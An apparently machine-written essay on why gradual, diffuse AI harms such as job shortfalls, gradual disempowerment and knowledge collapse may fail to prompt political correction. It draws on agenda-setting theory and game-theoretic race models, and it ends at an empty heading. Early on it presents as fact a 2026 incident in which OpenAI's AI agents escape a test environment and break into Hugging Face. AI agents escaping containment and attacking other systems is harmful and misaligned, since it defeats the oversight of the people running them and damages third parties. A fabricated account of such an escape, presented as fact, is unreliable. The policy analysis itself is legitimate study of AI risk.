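# Why Gradual and Diffuse AI Harms May Fail to Trigger Societal Correction

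## What makes a harm gradual, diffuse and hard to correct

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm suddenly, as when a faulty system causes an accident, or gradually, through changes that are each too small to alarm anybody. A harm is diffuse when it falls on many people, each of whom loses little or cannot tell that they have lost anything. Many harms are both gradual and diffuse. Whether a society will notice and repair such harms without a disaster forcing it to is a question for political science and public health as much as for computing.

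Two developments of 2026 lie near opposite ends of the range. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack and publicly claimed responsibility the next day (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page account, and two outside research organisations had published another 91 pages.

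The other development, a shortfall in white-collar jobs, has no date. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported in November that the United States has about 31.9 million such jobs, an estimated 1.5 million fewer than if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US, which produced the estimate, concluded that employers had never hired these workers, rather than laying them off. AI may be the reason, though the two groups also point to higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, describes a manager who decides not to hire this quarter and then makes the same decision again. Nobody gets a dismissal letter to show to a union or a journalist, and a graduate who would have had one of the jobs sees only an unsuccessful application.

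### Three properties that can come apart

If AI is behind the fall in hiring, that harm, unlike the break-in, is cumulative, hard to attribute, and not marked by any disaster.

A cumulative harm results from many acts that may each be harmless or nearly so. In *Beyond the individual*, a legal analysis of AI's effects on society, Smuha (2021) observed that such harm usually arises from widespread and repeated use of a system and becomes apparent only some time later. In medical terms, *acute* harm comes in a short, visible episode, while *chronic* harm comes from continuous exposure.

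Attribution means showing what caused a harm, either across a population, such as whether an exposure makes people ill more often (general causation), or in one person, such as whether it made a particular patient ill (specific causation). Even general causation is disputed for the missing jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the largest payroll software provider in the United States and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady. That pattern fits AI as a cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* instead attributes much of young graduates' trouble to a low rate of hiring, and notes that technology sector employment has fallen by only 0.7% since 2023.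 The size of the gap is also uncertain. Levanon extended the growth of 2015 to 2019 and estimated about 3 million missing jobs, twice the later figure, which used 2005 to 2019 as its baseline. Specific causation is harder still to show, because no rejected applicant could prove that a post closed because of AI rather than interest rates.

The third property is the absence of a *focusing event*, political scientists' term for a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. People who debate AI risk use the term *warning shot* for a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act. A shortfall against a trend line is neither of these, though the Hugging Face attack might be both.

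These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. Asbestosis, a lung disease, is slow but traceable. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a study of how injuries turn into legal claims, describes shipyard workers who assumed they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Once the workers came to see their condition as a problem, they had an employer and a manufacturer to hold responsible. Radioactive fallout is the reverse, with a sudden cause and harm that is hard to trace. The date of a nuclear test and the party responsible are known, but the cancers downwind appear years later and look like other cancers, and some of the sick do not know that they are sick.

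AI has also produced a mixed case, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines. The chatbot Grok generated fake images of real people, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The wave was sudden and its source was plain, but the harm was thinly spread. The paper suggests that on a five-level severity scale a single image might rate two or three, and only the millions together four or five. Mixed cases like this help separate the properties that make a harm hard to correct. If people win redress for a slow disease once they can trace its cause, for example, slowness by itself is not the main obstacle.

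### Correction as a chain of five links

Societal correction is the process by which a society notices a harm, attributes it to a cause, mobilises against it, makes rules and enforces them. The first three steps follow Felstiner and colleagues, who described the steps towards a legal dispute as *naming* (a person realises that an experience was injurious), *blaming* (they hold somebody responsible) and *claiming* (they ask for a remedy). Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the others drop out at the early steps. A society must also make and enforce rules, because a complaint that succeeds once does not bind anyone else.

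Harms are hard to notice when they leave nothing to inspect. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) pointed out that a dangerous answer from a chatbot can be copied and inspected, but a slow change in a user's confidence or willingness to consider other views may leave no equally clear trace. They use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use when safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes and single outputs.

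Attribution fails when a harm has too many possible causes, or too many contributors that each had a small effect. If a person grows more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both may be true. Smuha adds the problem of "many hands", which arises among the components of a system, among the staff of the organisation that uses it, and across the network of organisations that use similar systems.

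Even people who know what has harmed them may not act. Smuha describes a "threshold problem", in which each person's loss is too small to justify a challenge, and an "egocentrism problem", in which a person accepts a practice because it benefits them, although part of the harm falls on others. Diffuse harms are especially likely to go unchallenged because the total may be large even when no one's share justifies a lawsuit or an afternoon at a public meeting.

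Rules can also fail when a harm does not fit the law's categories. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds that European Union rules cover technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals but not the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Gomez and colleagues found a similar gap in the duty to report AI incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, sets thresholds such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people from a single incident, with no provision for adding small incidents together. Some harms, however, are what the researchers call *standing conditions*, which have no onset, no end and no incident to isolate. Their example is distress among chatbot users. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal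 thinking. Such a condition would trigger an alarm either constantly or never, depending on whether the rule counts it. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which accept some level of fraud as normal and raise the alarm when losses depart from it.

Governments can also lack political will when the categories are adequate. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with AI's disruption of work (*Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

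Enforcement, the last step, can fail for the same reasons as the first. When Smuha wrote, European law on AI-related harm relied largely on individuals to bring cases, and they generally had to show that a practice had infringed their rights or harmed them directly. People who cannot tell that they have been harmed will not sue. EU environmental law avoids this problem through public monitoring and through rights to information and legal challenge that do not require proof of personal injury.

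The links do not always operate in this order. For example, an agency may measure a pollutant before anyone complains about it. Success at one link also does not guarantee success at the next. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) developed the idea of a *creeping crisis*, a threat that builds up over a long period. Such a crisis can be common knowledge for years while governments only partly address it.

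### The argument and the harms it concerns

The worry about gradual and diffuse AI harms can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some harms from AI are cumulative, hard to attribute and unmarked by a disaster.
2. Societies correct mainly those harms that people can see and trace to a cause.
3. Nothing else will reliably prompt the correction of the AI harms in premise 1.
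4. Therefore these AI harms may go uncorrected.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The word "mainly" in premise 2 allows for exceptions, and if those exceptions have a common cause, such as a monitoring agency or good medical statistics, then people could build the equivalent for AI. The conclusion could also mean either that correction never comes or that it comes late. Late correction is damaging but bearable when people can still reverse the harm, but it may be impossible when the harm removes the means of reversing it.

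Treating the lack of visible damage as a sign of how well hidden the damage is could make the argument impossible to refute. Li and colleagues guard against this by not counting a change in people who use AI as evidence of harm until somebody specifies a bad outcome and examines how it relates to the use. They also maintain that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence that the harm is absent.

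Two harms serve as the main examples. The first, *gradual disempowerment*, is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The idea is close to the "accumulative" path to catastrophe that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts with a sudden, "decisive" one. People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. A government that automates its offices one at a time still answers to voters, but at each step it employs fewer officials who could refuse an improper order, and the public's loss of control can't be traced to the automation of any one office.

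*Epistemic quality* is how well a society's shared knowledge, sources and habits of judgement track the truth. AI might erode it through convincing forgeries, or through assistants that keep confirming their users' beliefs. The loss would also affect people who don't use AI. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, noted that disinformation and the decline of trust affect even people who never go on social media. Lower epistemic quality would also make correction harder, because a society relies on its shared knowledge to notice and attribute harms.

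### Why air pollution is the test case

Air pollution did chronic harm for generations, but governments eventually regulated it. Thomas and Bartolo give the example of a chemical plant that releases waste into the air once a week. Many neighbours do not know they are breathing it, and one who develops asthma cannot tell how much the plant contributed and how much was due to genes or other exposures. The harm is cumulative and hard to attribute, much like the harms in premise 1. But air pollution has also caused acute episodes, such as London's Great Smog of 1952, so researchers can study whether governments responded to the episodes or to the steady exposure between them. They can also compare the many cities and countries that have faced the same pollutants.

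The comparison with air pollution is imperfect, mostly in ways that make the AI case look harder. Instruments can measure smoke, but Smuha concedes that harm to something like the rule of law is far less tangible, even if one can break it down into parts and track those. People harmed by dirty air could also still vote and strike, whereas people disempowered by AI might not be able to. And because air pollution was eventually regulated, it can show that correcting a chronic harm is possible, but not how often such harms go uncorrected, since those that nobody ever noticed have left no history to study.

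For premise 1, theoretical work gives reasons to expect gradual disempowerment but does not show that it has begun. Field records show how work and knowledge have changed so far, but they seldom isolate AI as the cause. Comparing particular AI harms with chronic pollution helps to settle how many of them the premise covers. Premise 2 draws on theories of why governments respond more to events than to trends, the history of air regulation in Britain and the United States, and the record of responses to AI harms to date. Controlled experiments can test whether people notice slow losses at all, though over much shorter periods than the ones that matter here. The hardest tests of premise 3 come from comparisons between places that had similar air but regulated it differently, and from epidemiology, where researchers have demonstrated harms that no single victim could have traced.

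## Theories of why governments respond to events more than to trends

Political scientists explain in several ways why governments react to disasters and neglect slow trends, but they disagree about whether governments need a disaster to act. This matters for premise 2, that societies correct mainly the harms that people can see and trace. If a disaster is only one of several possible triggers, good statistics or a determined campaigner might prompt action instead.

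### How attention rises and fades

In the influential paper *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. In the first stage, some experts worry about a problem, but most people ignore it. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms people, who also become confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third, they learn how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from what causes the problem. In the fourth, they feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and their interest declines as another issue arises. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

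Public attention in this cycle does not follow the severity of the problem. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public took an interest than afterwards, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. He also remarked that a killer smog would help the ecologists' cause. A harm that causes no disaster would tend to stay in the first stage, although Downs allowed that alarm can begin for other reasons.

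According to Downs, the problems most likely to go through the cycle share three traits. A minority suffers from them much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves. The shortfall in white-collar jobs, if AI is causing it, has all three. A decline in epistemic quality fits the first trait less well because it affects nearly everyone. But Downs's reason for including that trait was that most people do not suffer enough to stay focused on the problem, which is also true when a loss is spread thinly over a whole population.

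Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished a body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. They found that activity declined after the peak but did not return to its old level, and in the five areas they compared it averaged 66% higher than before the peak. The comparison left out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was no more active afterwards than before. In their table, 17% of housing activity fell in the 1930s and an average of about 16% in each decade after the peak.

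Even with that exception, the pattern suggests that one burst of public attention can create an agency that keeps working after the public has lost interest. A gradual harm might therefore need only one burst to get a lasting response. But a count of government bodies can't show how many problems never received that attention.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examined why a government may ignore a known problem for years and then act within months. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have worked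 out, and politics, which includes the national mood and the party in power. Change becomes likely when a "policy window" opens and somebody joins the three streams. Kingdon called the people who put time and money into joining them *policy entrepreneurs*.

Officials learn of problems through indicators (statistics that record a change), feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. Kingdon thought that problems often need "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. A change of government can also open a policy window. A gradual AI harm could therefore reach the agenda without a disaster if somebody had measured it and had a remedy ready when sympathetic politicians took office, though nobody could predict when that would happen. Kingdon's theory is also loose enough to fit most outcomes after the fact. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*,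 DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and quoted a complaint from an earlier review that researchers share the theory's vocabulary but not its definitions.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined focusing events more strictly, as events that are sudden and relatively rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of it, affect a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland called them *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The word also helps researchers avoid the circularity of calling an event "focusing" only when a law has followed.

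Birkland and three co-authors later applied the definition to COVID-19 in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). They concluded that the pandemic was rare and harmful but neither sudden nor local, and that officials knew about the virus before the public did. The pandemic still dominated the political agenda because cases accumulated so fast. Slower threats also attracted some attention. Between 1995 and 2020, about eight additional human cases of avian influenza in a quarter were associated with roughly a third more entries on emerging diseases in the Congressional Record. The avian influenza outbreak lasted for years and never became a pandemic, yet it led American policymakers to re-examine how they managed health emergencies and who was liable for vaccines.

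The response to avian influenza is good evidence that indicators can prompt governments to act before a disaster. But officials were counting cases of a deadly disease, and they could easily imagine the pandemic that might follow. There is no agreed way to measure gradual disempowerment, and the outcome it might lead to does not resemble a familiar catastrophe.

### How often disasters lead to law

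Some disasters have changed the law quickly. DeLeo and colleagues cite the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which transformed aviation security. Many others have not, including school shootings, which command attention but seldom lead to new policy. Research on flooding also suggests that single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change, and that governments act after repeated experience of a problem, sometimes including their neighbours'.

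*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that a mass shooting in an American state raised the number of gun bills introduced there over the next year by about 15%. Per death, mass shootings had dozens of times the effect of other gun homicides, which kill far more people. But mass shootings had no significant effect on the laws enacted by Democratic legislatures, and Republican legislatures enacted more laws that loosened gun restrictions. The shootings drew legislators' attention, as theories of focusing events would suggest, but the laws that followed depended on each state's politics.

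A government can also respond on a large scale without correcting the underlying problem. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the autumn of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief programme. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects and did not try to prevent another one.

These studies show that a disaster does not always lead to new law. They cannot show whether new law requires a disaster, because they cover only what happened after disasters. To find out, researchers have to start with laws, or with harms that governments eventually corrected, and look for cases that no disaster preceded.

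### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a legislature can debate only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to small groups of officials, committee members and lobbyists who tend to share a view of their subject. These groups make minor adjustments to policy. Outsiders can weaken these groups' control by changing how people see the issue or by taking it to a court or another committee. Attention then attracts more attention, and policy may change a great deal in a few years. American nuclear power, one of the book's main examples, had already lost its favourable image and much of its political protection before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

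If this theory, known as *punctuated equilibrium*, is right, governments will probably do too little about a gradual harm for a long time and then do a lot at once. A court ruling or a successful campaign could trigger the larger response, but for gradual disempowerment it could come too late.

### Many small losses against one large gain

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the victims of a diffuse harm may do nothing even when they know about it. Suppose a practice costs ten million people $10 each and earns one firm $50 million. The public loses $100 million in total, so ending the practice would leave society $50 million better off.

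Now suppose that a campaign to end it would cost $2 million, or 20 cents per victim. The victims would all be better off if they all paid. But one person's 20 cents is a ten-millionth of the budget, and if the campaign succeeds, that person saves $10 whether or not they contributed. On purely selfish grounds, contributing makes sense only if it raises the chance of success by at least two percentage points, which it plainly does not. The firm, however, benefits from spending $2 million on lobbying as long as this lowers the chance of a ban by more than four percentage points. Many victims will not even look into the matter, since an hour of their time is worth more than $10.

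The size of the total loss therefore matters less than how it is divided. If the same $100 million fell on a hundred companies, each would lose $1 million and could afford a lawyer. Olson argued that large groups rarely organise unless they can compel people to contribute or offer members something extra, such as the insurance a trade union may provide.

People do sometimes overcome this obstacle. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson used the term *client politics* for policies that benefit a few at the expense of many, like the practice in the example. A rule against the practice would instead benefit many at the expense of a few, and Wilson called the fight for such a rule *entrepreneurial politics* because it depends on someone acting for people who do not organise themselves. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, and the US Clean Air Act of 1970, passed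 in the year of the first Earth Day, had a similar pattern of costs and benefits. However, a powerful firm may not need to lobby if, as Matthew Crenson argued about air pollution, its reputation keeps the issue off the agenda.

Olson's logic applies to sudden harms as well as gradual ones. Ten million people who each lost $10 overnight would have as little reason to organise as if they had lost it over several years. A disaster may prompt governments to act partly because it concentrates losses on identifiable victims, who have a strong motive to organise and whom journalists can interview.

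### The public as a thermostat

The main opposing theory gives disasters no special role. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed that people compare the amount of policy they want with the amount they have:

R = P* − P

Here R, the public's demand for more policy, is the difference between the level it wants, P*, and the current level, P. If the public wants protection at level 60 and has 50, R is 10. If a problem worsens and the desired level rises to 70, R doubles, and politicians who want to be re-elected have a reason to respond. Once they do, P rises and R falls. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion about defence and social spending, where support for further increases declined after spending went up.

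Opinion about the environment fits both this theory and the issue-attention cycle, depending on what pollsters ask. According to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, pollution largely disappeared from Americans' answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but they still supported protecting the environment when asked about it directly. People can consistently want something without thinking about it often. Still, Downs observed that attitudes had changed much faster than the environment, which suggests that the public was not simply responding to the level of pollution.

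The thermostatic model also assumes that the public can tell when conditions change. People notice inflation when they shop, and governments publish unemployment figures every month, but nobody publishes a monthly figure for epistemic quality. People may also come to expect unreliable information. P* could then fall as conditions worsen, and politicians would see no increase in demand. The model gives a good reason to doubt that correction always requires a disaster, but only for harms that the public can perceive and that don't lower the standard the public judges them by.

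### Warning shots and the race to build AI

People who expect a warning shot to bring AI under control are relying on the theory that governments respond to events. The warning shot would have to come from the same cause as the larger danger and push governments towards caution. Alarm can also lead a government to compete, as when the United States responded to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 by spending more on science and trying to catch up. A warning about one danger may not help with another. The AI incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, may lead to rules on containing AI agents without drawing attention to a slow loss of jobs or shared knowledge.

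Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that a warning shot would slow even the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The model, which dates from December 2025, has two players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

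Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys if leading has a higher payoff than following. Both payoffs include the same catastrophe term, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the catastrophe would be.

In an invented example, the winner takes everything (S = 0), I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100. Each player will race once V passes 20, but the leader can expect to gain only if V exceeds 120. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a player deploys despite expecting a loss, because following would be worse. If a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would do twice as much damage (D = 200), the leader can expect to gain only if V exceeds 220, but both will still race once V passes 20. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to avoid the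 war, so the harm a war would do still deters it from striking.

A penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. With a liability of 50, the racing threshold in the example rises from 20 to 70. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D would raise it to the level that a planner concerned with both players would choose, but concedes that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize would also work, though the share here would have to be about 45%. A warning shot therefore matters in the model mainly if it leads governments to change the payoffs. In Tan's text, a developer forfeits its deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong, but in the equation it pays only if the AGI proves unsafe. If the developer were certain to forfeit 50, the threshold would rise to 120.

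The cancellation depends on what happens when a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys with the same chance of catastrophe, so that waiting makes nobody safer. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise neither player deploys and both receive nothing. With S = 0, the racing threshold becomes:

V = (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

D now disappears only if q is exactly 1. The warning shot raises the threshold from 30 to 40 if q is 0.9, and from 70 to 120 if q is 0.5. The warning shot might also reduce q, if each player could see that the other was frightened. Similarly, in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas a player already in a race must take the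 rival's acceleration for granted. That may be true of some rivals, but Tan assumes they behave this way rather than proving it mathematically.

Tan mainly considers how a warning shot changes the estimated cost, but it could also change beliefs about π, the probability that AGI is safe. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the original threshold would double from 20 to 40. Beliefs about the rival can have the opposite effect. If a player thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 48% chance, raising D from 100 to 200 lowers that player's threshold from 16 to 12, because beating a less careful rival matters more. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and cites leaders of AI companies who have justified racing this way. By the same formula, a player who thought itself less careful than its rival would hold back, though few developers are likely to see themselves that way.

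The model fits gradual harms less well, since they seldom involve a single winner or a single moment of deployment. But a shared harm can still cancel out when it is gradual. If its competitors are going to automate anyway, a company will suffer much the same loss of human influence over the economy whether or not it replaces its own staff with AI, so knowing about the harm gives it little reason to hold back. Without a disaster to prompt new liability rules, the pressure for them would have to come from statistics, campaigners or voters.

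## The theoretical case that gradual disempowerment weakens correction

Statistics, campaigners and voters can bring about a new rule only if rule-makers have some reason to respond. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections may give rule-makers less reason to respond than their need for ordinary people's work, money and cooperation. If AI ends that need, people will lose influence and some of the means of regaining it.

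### Why institutions serve the people they depend on

The argument begins with how institutions now depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mainly by doing work that companies need. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to culture, since beliefs that ruined the communities holding them usually died out with those communities.

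Dependence of this kind also lets people press for correction by withholding their work or cooperation. Strikers do not have to prove which decision injured which worker, and officials can refuse an improper order without waiting for a new law, so this pressure can work even when nobody could win a lawsuit. Without it, people would have to rely more on votes and courts, which work best when people can tell who did what.

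The main evidence that a government's dependence on its citizens matters comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that citizens who pay no tax engage less in politics, and that their governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway, which built its democratic institutions before it found oil, kept them afterwards, and politicians court the votes of retired people, who do little paid work. Formal rights can evidently outlast economic dependence, at least in a country where most adults still work. Nobody knows how long they would last in a country that needed hardly anyone's labour, because no such country has existed.

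### How sensible replacements add up

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations to hand that work over. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that trusts its AI systems. A government that relies on human analysts may fear falling behind countries that use AI. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but face few such costs for AI.

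The expectation of automation can have the same effect as automation itself. If students think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to train for it. Employers then find fewer qualified applicants, which gives them another reason to automate.

These decisions could cause people to lose control without anybody wanting that to happen, and the loss might not show up in the usual statistics, such as output and household income. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, the economy grows quickly and people live well on dividends or government payments, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions.

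*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this process is unlikely to disempower everyone. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the companies and computers, and AI could invest their income for them. Governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. The essay predicts that power will concentrate among owners, executives and officials. It gives a rough guess that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not intend. It also argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control themselves.

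Replies to the essay, some from the original paper's co-authors, challenge the idea that ownership would protect people. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people who live entirely on savings may starve if they lose them, whereas workers can still earn a wage. Legal ownership can also become a formality. For example, the British tax authority collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed, though that history fits a violent takeover better than a slow one.

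The disagreement matters more for the fate of the elite than for correction, because either outcome would leave most people unable to force a change. In the essay's version, though, a small group could still make a change if it suited them.

Matthew Barnett has questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming worse off, and most other people gained. People might similarly live on legally protected property, as many pensioners do, and trade with AI systems whose own interests could deserve moral weight. Barnett may be right about living standards, but his objection depends on the arrangement staying good without correction. If it later began to harm people who had lost their power, they would have no way to correct it.

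### Why noticing might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would not necessarily notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate to stop it, mainly because a remedy in one part of society can increase the danger in another.

Suppose workers notice their falling share of income and persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an allowance. The policy replaces the lost wages, but the government now gets its revenue from AI companies, and citizens get their income from the government. This gives the state more leverage over citizens and leaves them with less over the state. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content likewise gains more power over what they read and hear. The companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

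This answer is mostly about mobilising and making rules. It gives less reason to think people would fail to notice the harms, and a failure to notice may be easier to fix. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation, which they treat as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Regular figures on these measures could give officials the indicators they need under theories of agenda-setting.

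The author's comment below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a sharper difficulty. If the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, and all three serve people reasonably well today, they might keep one another working well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between them carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. That is plausible, but it means that reinforcement alone cannot explain why things would get worse. The decline has to start with the competitive pressure to replace people, so the argument is only as strong as the case for that pressure.

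Two related theories describe how harms might combine. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. In her theory, small disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no such event. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents after years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses, and distrust hampers the emergency response. Everyone notices this disaster, but by then society can no longer make use of the warning.

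Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers several AI harms that together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. One reason is that some of them reduce society's ability to deal with the others, in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies can use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain's health service.
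- Wealthy people can buy protection, for example by using a private hospital when a public one shuts down, and so have less reason to act.
- Disinformation and rapid change can make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

The third item is a reason to doubt that a small elite would step in, because the people best able to correct a harm might be the ones who feel it least.

Bales aims to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to investigate, and so concentrates on how things could go badly. In a footnote, Bales acknowledges that the interaction could also run the other way, with dramatic AI accidents leading to careful regulation that also reduces other harms. AI might also make governments more capable. The model describes ways correction could weaken, but it does not estimate whether they would outweigh the ways it could improve.

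### When the harm affects shared knowledge

A decline in the quality of shared knowledge would weaken correction more directly, because people rely on that knowledge to notice and trace harms. If forged documents become common, a true report of harm becomes less convincing, because those responsible can dismiss it as another forgery. People would also need reliable information to notice the decline itself.

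Private contacts might not make up for the loss. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, synthetic messages imitate friends and relatives so well that people cannot rely on personal correspondence either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies slowly learned to deal with spam and online radicalisation, but AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. The danger remains partly hypothetical. Bales wrote in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results so far, and that language models might also help detect disinformation.

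Knowledge could decline even if nobody spread falsehoods. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) models a community whose members can learn by traditional methods or from a cheaper AI source. The AI source reproduces common, central knowledge and leaves out the rare parts. People can still pay more for the full range if they think it worthwhile. In the default version, a 20% discount on AI-generated content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did.

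Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled a different cause in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). When people work something out for themselves, they make a better decision and also add a little to the general knowledge that everybody uses. AI advice tailored to a person's situation replaces that effort, so the addition to general knowledge is lost too.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose working through a problem costs a person $5 of effort, improves that person's decision by $8, and gives other people knowledge worth $4 in total. If everyone does the work, each person is $7 better off on average ($8 minus $5, plus $4 from the work of others). Now suppose AI offers free advice worth $6. Doing the work would then improve a person's decision by only another $2, which is less than the $5 of effort, so everyone stops and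 ends up $6 better off instead of $7.

People would still do the work if the advice were worth less than $3, and they would be better off relying on AI, despite the loss of shared knowledge, if it were worth more than $7. In this example, then, AI leaves people worse off only when its advice is moderately good, worth between $3 and $7. Acemoglu and his co-authors reach a more pessimistic result because, in their model, general knowledge builds up or runs down over time, and personal advice cannot fully replace it. If people readily cut back their own effort and AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

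Neither model includes politics, but both help explain why complaints might not arise. In the example, each person who switches to AI gains $3, whatever anyone else does. The loss comes from other people's choices, and nobody is notified of it. Both models depend on assumptions about what AI supplies. A system that reliably found rare facts, or that published new knowledge of its own, could reverse the result.

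### A simple model of the chance to act

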